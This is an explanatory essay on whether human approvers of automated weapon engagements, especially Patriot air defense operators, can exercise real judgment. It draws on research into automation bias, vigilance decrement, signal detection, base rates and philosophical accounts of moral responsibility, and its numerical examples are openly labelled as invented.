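# Can the people who approve weapon engagements exercise real judgment? The human factors evidence

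## What an engagement approver does and what responsibility requires of one

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles. Its operators sit at consoles in an engagement control station, where a computer represents each moving object the radar detects with a *track*, a symbol with a classification attached. Depending on the mode the crew has selected, the operator must either authorize a launch or step in to prevent one. In many newer weapons, software similarly detects, classifies and recommends targets, and a person approves or vetoes the attack. An *engagement approver* is a person whose consent a weapon needs before it fires, or who can stop it from firing.

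The US Department of Defense, in its 2023 summary of its directive on autonomy in weapons, requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. Whether approvers can do so depends on what they can notice, understand and change in the time they have. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines, have gathered evidence on this for several decades.

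### From detection to launch

Hawley (2017) describes the steps of a Patriot engagement in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system for more than 35 years. Radar detects an object and the system classifies it, while the crew brings in outside information and context. The crew then determines whether the object is hostile and a valid target by forming a picture of the situation and applying the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when soldiers may shoot. The next step is the decision whether to fire. If the decision is to fire, the system launches a missile, which maneuvers to the target, and the operator can still abort it in flight.

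The machine detects, classifies, launches and guides in every engagement, but the mode switch changes what the operator decides. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorizes it, which is *approval by consent*. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it, which is *approval by veto*. If the operator does nothing, because of distraction, doubt or a late start, a missile launches only in automatic mode.

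Operator approval and operator veto are adjacent levels on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. But Hawley sees a break between Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which continued the line of earlier air defense systems, and its automatic mode, whose engagement logic came from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic missile system. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is more likely to misclassify a track, and its automatic mode has few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", places in the process where an operator can influence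 the engagement.

The Army still had reasons to keep the mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to take part in every detail of the engagement, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried to approve each shot.

An operator in automatic mode exercises *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for an automated process, watching it and intervening when needed. Policy writers often describe this as having a human "on the loop", and approval by consent as having a human "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, roughly matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of operator-supervised autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, respectively. The same article gives an example in which the hardware does not determine the category. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius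 drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. Whether a weapon needs the operator's consent or only allows a veto can therefore depend on settings and standing orders, which a commander can change without changing the weapon.

### Ways of using a machine's advice badly

To approve engagements well, an operator needs *situation awareness*, which Hawley and colleagues define, following the psychologist Mica Endsley, as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what comes next. A Patriot operator might perceive a track, understand that it follows a civil air route, and project that it will pass overhead without attacking. Researchers can measure each part, for instance by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator.

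*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, in place of checking other information. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows. Under approval by veto, an approver can follow a wrong recommendation by doing nothing, so letting a wrong engagement run counts as a commission error.

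Automation bias covers less than people often suppose. Jovchevski and colleagues count an operator who follows a wrong recommendation as biased only if other evidence contradicted the recommendation and the operator could have obtained that evidence. Otherwise the operator has made a mistake, perhaps a fatal one, but has not shown bias.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system too rarely because it has been reliable. The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting machine advice that would have improved the decision. Researchers have documented it in people who have seen an algorithm err. Hawley describes a military version in which operators who trust the automation too little hold it back during a mass missile attack and cannot handle the load themselves. Refusing a recommendation is therefore not proof of good judgment, since an approver who turns down correct recommendations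 can leave a city or a ship undefended.

### Hits, false alarms and the evidence a person demands

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, can be used to distinguish these failings. Suppose an operator sees 100 hostile and 100 friendly tracks and labels each one. Labeling a hostile track hostile is a *hit*, and labeling a friendly track hostile is a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity* is how well the operator separates hostile from friendly tracks, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the operator requires before labeling a track hostile. The counts below are invented.

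| Operator | Hits (of 100 hostile) | False alarms (of 100 friendly) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Same operator, told to let nothing through | 93 | 42 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Same operator, ordinary orders, with an extra source of information | 90 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of hostile tracks that the operator labels hostile, F is the share of friendly tracks labeled hostile, and z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is zero when the operator leans neither way and negative when the operator is readier to say "hostile" on weaker evidence. Both formulas assume that the evidence from friendly and hostile tracks forms two bell curves of equal width.

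After the order to let nothing through, the operator catches 13 more hostile tracks but also judges 22 more friendly ones hostile. The operator is no better at telling the two apart, although the hits alone would suggest an improvement. With the extra source of information, the operator does get better at telling them apart, so hits rise and false alarms fall.

The same reasoning applies when an approver judges a machine's recommendation. If a system's "hostile" calls are right 95 times in 100 and an approver authorizes all of them, the approver is also right 95 times in 100. But the approver authorizes the wrong calls as readily as the right ones, so their sensitivity to the machine's errors is zero. A good record for the person and the machine together is therefore not evidence that the person contributed anything.

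### What responsibility requires

Official wording offers little help in deciding when an approver's consent amounts to a judgment. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It does require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to Just Security the phrase has no agreed definition, and US diplomats called it deliberately flexible in 2016 because the right level depends on circumstances. The White House had ordered a review of the directive when the article appeared. Hawley writes that an older requirement for "positive human control" of air defense systems was never clearly defined, and that developers and users claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

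Philosophers usually set two requirements for holding a person responsible for an act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the act and must have been suitably aware, which is called the *epistemic condition*. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he lacked the relevant awareness, and it seems wrong to blame him unless the mistake was itself his fault. Philosophers discuss awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. An operator who authorizes a shot at an airliner, believing it is a ballistic missile, is in John's position. The operator knows that a missile will launch but not that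 it will kill passengers.

Some philosophers treat awareness as part of control. On their view, an operator who has a working abort switch but doesn't know when to use it lacks control as well as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* summarizes the dispute over this view.

For someone who approves or rejects a machine's recommendations, these requirements yield four conditions. The approver needs evidence other than the machine's verdict, the ability to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one, enough time and attention to do so, and the power to refuse. These conditions are a working test for reading the research, not a legal standard. An approver who fails to meet one may still be legally liable.

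An approver needs evidence besides the label because responsibility requires awareness of the action. An approver who sees only the label "hostile" can believe only that the target is hostile. When the label is right, that belief is true, and many philosophers think a true belief is enough for responsibility even if it falls short of knowledge. In their example, a poisoner buys real arsenic from a notorious liar. He had poor grounds for believing it was arsenic, but he is no less to blame for the death. The need for other evidence therefore matters mainly when the machine is wrong, because an approver who has only the label cannot discover the error.

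Ability is a separate condition because evidence on a screen helps only a person who can interpret it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* raises the question of whether blame requires actual awareness or only the capacity for it. An approver with zero sensitivity to the machine's errors has neither, and so fails to meet the requirement on either view.

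Time and attention matter because an approver may be unable to use evidence that is present. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise the role requires, making their best effort, could recognize it as contrary. Evidence does not count as accessible if the display design or the workload makes it unusable in practice.

Responsibility requires control, so an approver must be able to refuse an engagement. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people deserve blame only if they also believed they had alternatives. Others hold that someone who wrongly believed there was no alternative can still be to blame. Either way, an abort switch that standing orders forbid an operator to use gives very little control.

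The four conditions may be more than responsibility requires. Some philosophers hold that believing someone might be harmed is enough to make a person responsible for the harm, and every approver knows that the weapon kills and that the machine sometimes errs. Others require a belief about the particular kind of harm that occurred. If the first view is right, an approver who fails the four conditions is still responsible for having accepted a known risk. But that responsibility would be the same for every track the approver ever approved, and it falls equally on the commanders who chose to rely on the system, so it does not show that the approver judged this particular target.

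### Ignorance that excuses and neglect that does not

An operator who gives a wrong approval has an excuse if they could not have known better, but not if they had the means to know. Jovchevski and colleagues divide the operators who had the means to know into two groups. In what they call weak automation bias, the operator never looks at the accessible evidence, which they regard as negligence. In strong automation bias, the operator looks, sees that the evidence contradicts the machine, and follows the machine anyway.

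Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the system's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one with an error 38 times, or in about 7 percent of all assisted estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure of themselves its users are. Their argument is persuasive for the group's results as a whole. It is less so for a single expert, who may be quite reasonable to defer to a system with a good record when unsure, and who could not know beforehand which switches would turn out badly.

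Philosophers also disagree about knowledge that a person has but does not call to mind. An operator might have learned in training that the radar sometimes reports missiles that do not exist, but not think of it in the minute before a launch. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a conscious belief at the time of acting, so this operator has an excuse. Others hold that a dormant belief is enough, just as we blame a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The second view fits ordinary judgment better, but it is hard to apply to an approver who had only seconds to remember. The question then is whether the approver had enough time and attention to recall what they knew.

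Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that causes one's own later ignorance a "benighting act". John would have committed one if he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers hold that such ignorance does not fully excuse. A minority argues that blame always requires awareness, so John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he didn't know, the same test applies to whatever earlier act caused that ignorance, and so on, until very few people are to blame for anything they did in ignorance. Those who think the capacity for awareness is enough can blame John for discarding the booklet if he could have realized it was wrong, even if he didn't.

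A soldier's ignorance is often the result of someone else's act. Operators do not design their displays or decide how long their training lasts. Hawley similarly argues that the Patriot crews who shot down a British and a US aircraft in 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do.

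## What theory predicted about supervising automated weapons

The Patriot crews of 2003 held a kind of job that had worried psychologists for twenty years. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had great responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why people would do such work badly. It dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but most of its argument also applies to a person who approves weapon engagements.

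### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. In a plant, this usually means watching the automatic controls and, when they fail, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

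Patriot's designers followed the same pattern, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). They expected operators to handle whatever the system could not, but neither they nor the testers paid much explicit attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could perform them, or how to train someone for them.

The work left to the operator is also the hardest. An operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the situation probably calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. In an easy case for an engagement approver, such as an object that rises from enemy territory and falls along a ballistic arc, the software will probably classify the object correctly, and the approver's consent adds nothing. The approver makes a difference only when the software is wrong, which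 is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. The approver must then recognize the error after weeks of agreeing with the software.

Supervisors also lose practice at the hard part of the job. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who bring a process to a new level smoothly, in very few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who only monitors for long enough becomes a novice again. This manual skill matters little to an approver who presses a button, but Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody would be able to replace. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 restatement of her argument, adds that unskilled supervisors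 would not know what to look for.

Air defense operators who identified aircraft with little help from software had to learn how friendly aircraft behave when they are lost, damaged or off their planned route. Operators who have only ever confirmed the software's classifications may never learn this. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command and Control Systems*, cites a similar remark that air traffic controllers need less understanding to choose from a computer's list of solutions than to work one out themselves. Approving a single recommendation presumably takes even less understanding.

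Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been watching and must suddenly act decides on minimal information. Bainbridge thinks that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds and without warning, and that engineers who cannot provide one should not build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

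That advice is harder to follow in missile defense. A plant operator can often shut the process down, but an approver has no equally safe choice, since holding fire may let a real missile through. People would also die if missiles came and no defense had been built.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge thought that even a motivated person could not keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

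Hawley's 1994 report applies this to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which kept operators involved by requiring a number of manual keyboard entries and switch actions. He saw little difference between these and rote log entries, because operators made them mechanically in response to the machine's decisions. These manual steps left commanders with the impression that a person had a meaningful part in the engagement.

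Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task", and it would apply even to an operator who never tired. Engineers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask the person to check that it does it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and there is little reason to trust that judgment if management automated the task because human judgment was not good enough.

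Bainbridge's objection applies fully only to an engagement approver who has no evidence beyond what the machine has already used. No approver can rework the radar's classification of a track in the time available, but an approver may have information the radar lacks, such as the route of a returning flight or a pilot's radio call. That information can give the approver grounds to doubt the machine's conclusion without following how the machine reached it.

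Properly checking a computer's decisions also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She recommended that when a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods are technically better. Against an incoming missile, slowing the computer to a person's pace may defeat its purpose.

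### Where approval falls among the stages of automation

Sheridan's ten-level scale gives a system a single level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages and allows each its own level. A Patriot engagement in semi-automatic mode divides roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the system does | What the operator can add |
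|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects and tracks objects | Reports from outside the system |
| Analyzing information | Software classifies each track | Context, such as known flight routes |
| Choosing an action | Software recommends an engagement | Consent or refusal |
| Carrying out the action | System launches and the missile steers itself | An order to abort in flight |

A weapon that recommends an engagement and awaits approval is thus highly automated at three of the four stages. The person consents at the third stage, after the machine has done most of the finding and interpreting. Switching Patriot to automatic mode changes only that stage, from level five (consent) to level six (veto).

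Two weapons that require human consent can differ greatly at the analysis stage. One might show the approver the camera image behind its recommendation, and the other only the word "hostile". A policy that requires only a human in the loop does not distinguish between them.

Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Designers evaluate automation mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. In Hawley and colleagues' summary, designers should consider the need for people to participate actively, even if the system then performs somewhat worse than full automation could in theory.

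### Rare missiles and frequent friendly aircraft

How much an approver should trust a "missile" call depends on both the machine's accuracy and the mix of missiles and aircraft in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, for the first 30 days of combat in the 2003 Iraq war. There were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties, or individual flights.

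Suppose that Patriot detects 99 percent of missiles and wrongly calls one sortie in every 1,000 a missile. Both rates are invented, and the Board's full report on Patriot's performance is classified. The *positive predictive value* is the share of the system's "missile" calls that are correct:

(9 × 0.99) / (9 × 0.99 + 41,000 × 0.001) = 8.9 / (8.9 + 41) ≈ 0.18

The machine classifies 99.9 percent of the aircraft correctly, but about 18 percent of its calls are right, because it makes about nine true calls and 41 false ones. Perfect detection would not help, since nine true calls out of 50 is still 18 percent. For half the calls to be right, the false-call rate would have to fall to about one in 4,600 sorties.

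With 900 missiles instead of nine, the same machine would make 891 correct calls and 41 false ones, so about 96 percent would be right. According to Brookings, the Patriot batteries deployed expecting heavy missile attacks. Crews who learned how much to trust the system in exercises full of missiles would trust it far too much over Iraq, even if its error rates were the same in both places.

An approver with independent evidence can improve on the machine. The next table shows how the 50 or so calls would be handled by the three invented operators from the previous section's signal detection example, and by an approver who consents to everything.

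| Approver | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consents to every call | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| Ordinary orders (80% hits, 20% false alarms) | 7.1 | 8.2 | 47% |
| Told to let nothing through (93%, 42%) | 8.3 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Extra source of information (90%, 10%) | 8.0 | 4.1 | 66% |

The operator with the extra source spares about 37 friendly aircraft and lets through about one missile that the machine had identified, but a third of the engagements are still mistakes. The table also overstates the performance of all three operators who use their own judgment, because it assumes that their errors are unrelated to the machine's. If they look at the same radar data, they may misidentify the same aircraft that the software did.

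This arithmetic illustrates a risk and does not reconstruct the war. It includes every sortie, though no battery could have seen them all, and gives each one a single chance of a false call. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is a much better record than 18 percent, but it counts the shots the units took, not the calls the system made, so the false-call rate can't be calculated from it.

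### Hawley's warning of 1992

When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army advised crews not to use its automatic mode. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, supported the view that the software was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and nothing went wrong apart from some anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

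In 1992, Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army was headed for trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He tried to persuade system and training developers but failed. He then wrote a working paper that summarized the research and applied it to air defense.

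That version remained unpublished. Hawley and two colleagues published a successor in 2005, but it includes material on the 2003 war, so it doesn't show exactly what he had foreseen. His 1994 report, on work he did between October 1992 and September 1993, is a better guide to his thinking at the time. It names two main dangers of badly designed automation, that operators lose awareness of the situation and that their skills decay. Its remarks on keystrokes in semi-automatic mode make clear that, although he objected to automatic mode, he did not endorse approval by consent as the Army practiced it.

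He proposed instead to let operators vary how much they handed over to the machine. They might identify some tracks almost manually, for instance, then let the machine handle the engagement. But he admitted that he had no empirical evidence that this would preserve awareness or skill, and he doubted that operators would adjust the automation as rationally as the idea required.

After the shootdowns of 2003, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer from the investigating team later told Hawley that it had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in the war. This account comes from Hawley himself, in 2017, and a paper that lists many ways for automation to fail is likely to match some part of any later accident. Still, he had named the system, the mode and the kind of mistake eleven years in advance. He claims no more than that. He writes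 that human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting how many or when.

### The size of the effects, and whether training removes them

Bainbridge gives reasons to expect monitoring to suffer, but apart from the half-hour limit she offers hardly any quantities. Her argument would fit both an approver who misses one wrong recommendation in 20 and one who misses 19 in 20, though the two would differ enormously in how far anyone could hold them responsible. Hawley and colleagues describe many of the conclusions in this field as rules of thumb.

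Hawley had planned to test how different kinds of automation affected air defense operators. His 1994 report describes the simulator he meant to use, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. His team finished the first of three prototypes in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of funds before the third was complete, and the experiments never took place.

The four-stage model also has critics. In a response to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what observers see there. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that adjusting the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. If the critics are right, results from simplified tasks may be a poor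 guide to how a Patriot crew behaves. The dispute is hard to settle without observations of real operators.

Theoretical work is also inconclusive about training. Bainbridge thought operators who could not spend part of each shift in manual control would need simulators. This would apply to approvers, who cannot practice on live engagements. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

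Hawley and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite research on expertise in other fields, in which highly skilled people kept track of a situation with less effort and regained their understanding of it faster after an interruption. The Army would need realistic scenarios, detailed feedback and time to train people to this level. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that his team tried such a program on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with positive results. The article gives no scores, and the Army did little to follow it up. Hawley also notes that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army's personnel system moves them on too soon.

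By 2017, he wrote, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. The Army had by then added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. But the courses had not become much longer, so the tests are evidence that the Army's modest changes were not enough. They don't show what years of deliberate practice might achieve.

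## Experiments on sustained attention and checking automated systems

Bainbridge's half-hour limit goes back to research from the Second World War. Radar observers in British aircraft searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer a flight lasted, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and his experiments began the systematic study of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Psychologists call the fall in detections as a watch goes on the *vigilance decrement*.

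### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one equal step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in 100.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Later experiments showed a similar decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

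Mackworth also varied the conditions. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully. Others did the test while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall until the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, and then they improved sharply. A third group could see a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but they did no better.

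Researchers disagree about why the telephone call worked. Shalev describes the message as motivating. *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of research, counts the call as an interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. If the review is right, a commander who wants an alert crew should give it breaks rather than urge it to pay attention.

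### What changes during a watch

An observer who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity, may want more evidence before reporting, or may have stopped looking for a while. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that detection rates alone cannot separate these possibilities.

For an engagement approver, the "signal" to detect is a wrong recommendation. An approver with a stricter criterion can still recognize the error but needs stronger grounds before objecting, whereas one whose mind has wandered has not examined the recommendation.

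Klein and Feltmate trace a long dispute over whether observers lose sensitivity or become more cautious. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further studies in the 1970s and concluded that a stricter criterion usually explained most or all of the decrement. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent. See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The average effect size was fairly large, at 0.71.

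Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses are an artifact of tasks so easy that observers almost never raise a false alarm. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 3.5 catches 84 percent of signals early in a watch and wrongly reports 0.6 percent of harmless events. Later the observer becomes more cautious, so hits fall to 69 percent and false alarms to 0.1 percent, while d′ stays at 3.5. With only 100 harmless events in each period, a researcher may well count no false alarms in either. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, the researcher enters half a false alarm for each period and gets a d′ of 3.6 early and 3.1 late. The observer then appears to have become worse at detecting signals, despite only having become more reluctant to report them.

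Thomson and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues have disputed both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate think it unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity losses in every kind of watch.

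Recent work gives more weight to lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one study found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but that later studies using the same method confirmed only the criterion shift and the lapses. Sensitivity also seems to decline less when events are infrequent. An approver who sees few recommendations is therefore more likely to become inattentive or reluctant to object than to lose the ability to spot an error. That approver could still be said to have the skill that responsibility requires while lacking the attention it requires.

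### Too little work or too much

Many psychologists used to regard watching as easy work that let people become drowsy. On this *underload* account, the mind drifts because the task does not occupy it. The rival *resource* account is that constantly telling signals from non-signals uses up mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. A third explanation is that observers at first expect signals to be more common than they are, and report them less often as they learn the true rate.

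If underload alone explained lapses in attention, a more complex task should keep people alert, and if limited mental resources alone did, it should tire them sooner. Experiments have found both effects. In one study, observers who watched three displays began to miss signals from the start. In others, people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed signals throughout. The resource account better explains the effect of pace. Detection declines faster when harmless events come quickly, and faster still when people must compare each event with a standard held in memory.

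The view that people's performance declines during a long watch because their mental resources run down also fits evidence that watching is tiring. In one three-hour experiment, a monotonous watching task raised people's stress hormones, as did a busy task with levers and pedals. In another, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes. Observers also tend to rate watching as more mentally demanding than mental arithmetic. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed this research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that watching makes people more distressed and less engaged, especially when the task is difficult. Grier (2003) also attributes the decline in performance to falling resources, not falling arousal.

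But such findings don't settle the cause, because someone fighting boredom to stay awake might also feel strained and report a heavy workload. Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single explanation will cover every case, and the mixed results with complex tasks support this view.

The underload explanation suggests giving approvers more to do, the depletion explanation suggests shorter shifts, and the expectation explanation suggests changing what approvers learn to expect. Some evidence supports the last approach. People who first practice with frequent signals detect more later, even when signals have become rare.

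Johnson and McMenemy had US soldiers do three hours of simulated sentry duty, standing in a foxhole position and firing a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers became slower to detect targets, and their mood changed from vigor to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

### Watching a machine that does the watching

Mackworth's observers had to find the signal themselves, whereas an approver often supervises a machine that finds it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people check such a machine. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the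 participants were supposed to catch.

For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

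When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The complacency seems to have come from divided attention. People with other work to do neglected the task that a consistent machine seemed to be handling well, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention until the machine makes a serious mistake. An approver who also handles radio calls, reports and other tracks would face the same temptation.

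People who only monitored performed well, which seems to conflict with Mackworth's results. Signal visibility may explain some of the difference, since detection declines less over time when signals are strong and remain on display. A missed malfunction may have been much easier to see than a skipped step lasting one second.

Sessions of half an hour cannot show what happens over a whole shift. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the longer experiments. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours while software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly. The system needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed. Cummings and colleagues concluded that both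 system designers and those who choose operators should take such boredom into account.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant complete two four-hour sessions, one with alerts to draw them back to the task and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the time, but may not suit those who could concentrate without them. Giving every crew the same alerts might therefore disturb the operators who need them least.

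### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets when they know that they must examine every image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer.

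The finding that people miss rare targets more often may be the closest of these laboratory findings to an approver's position. If a targeting system is right nine times in ten, the approver sees a wrong recommendation in one case in ten. Improving the system makes its errors rarer, and so perhaps easier to miss. If so, the approver would let through fewer wrong engagements in total but a larger share of the system's errors.

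Experience does not protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, notes that researchers have found it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, and that it is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms, which for an approver means rejecting correct recommendations.

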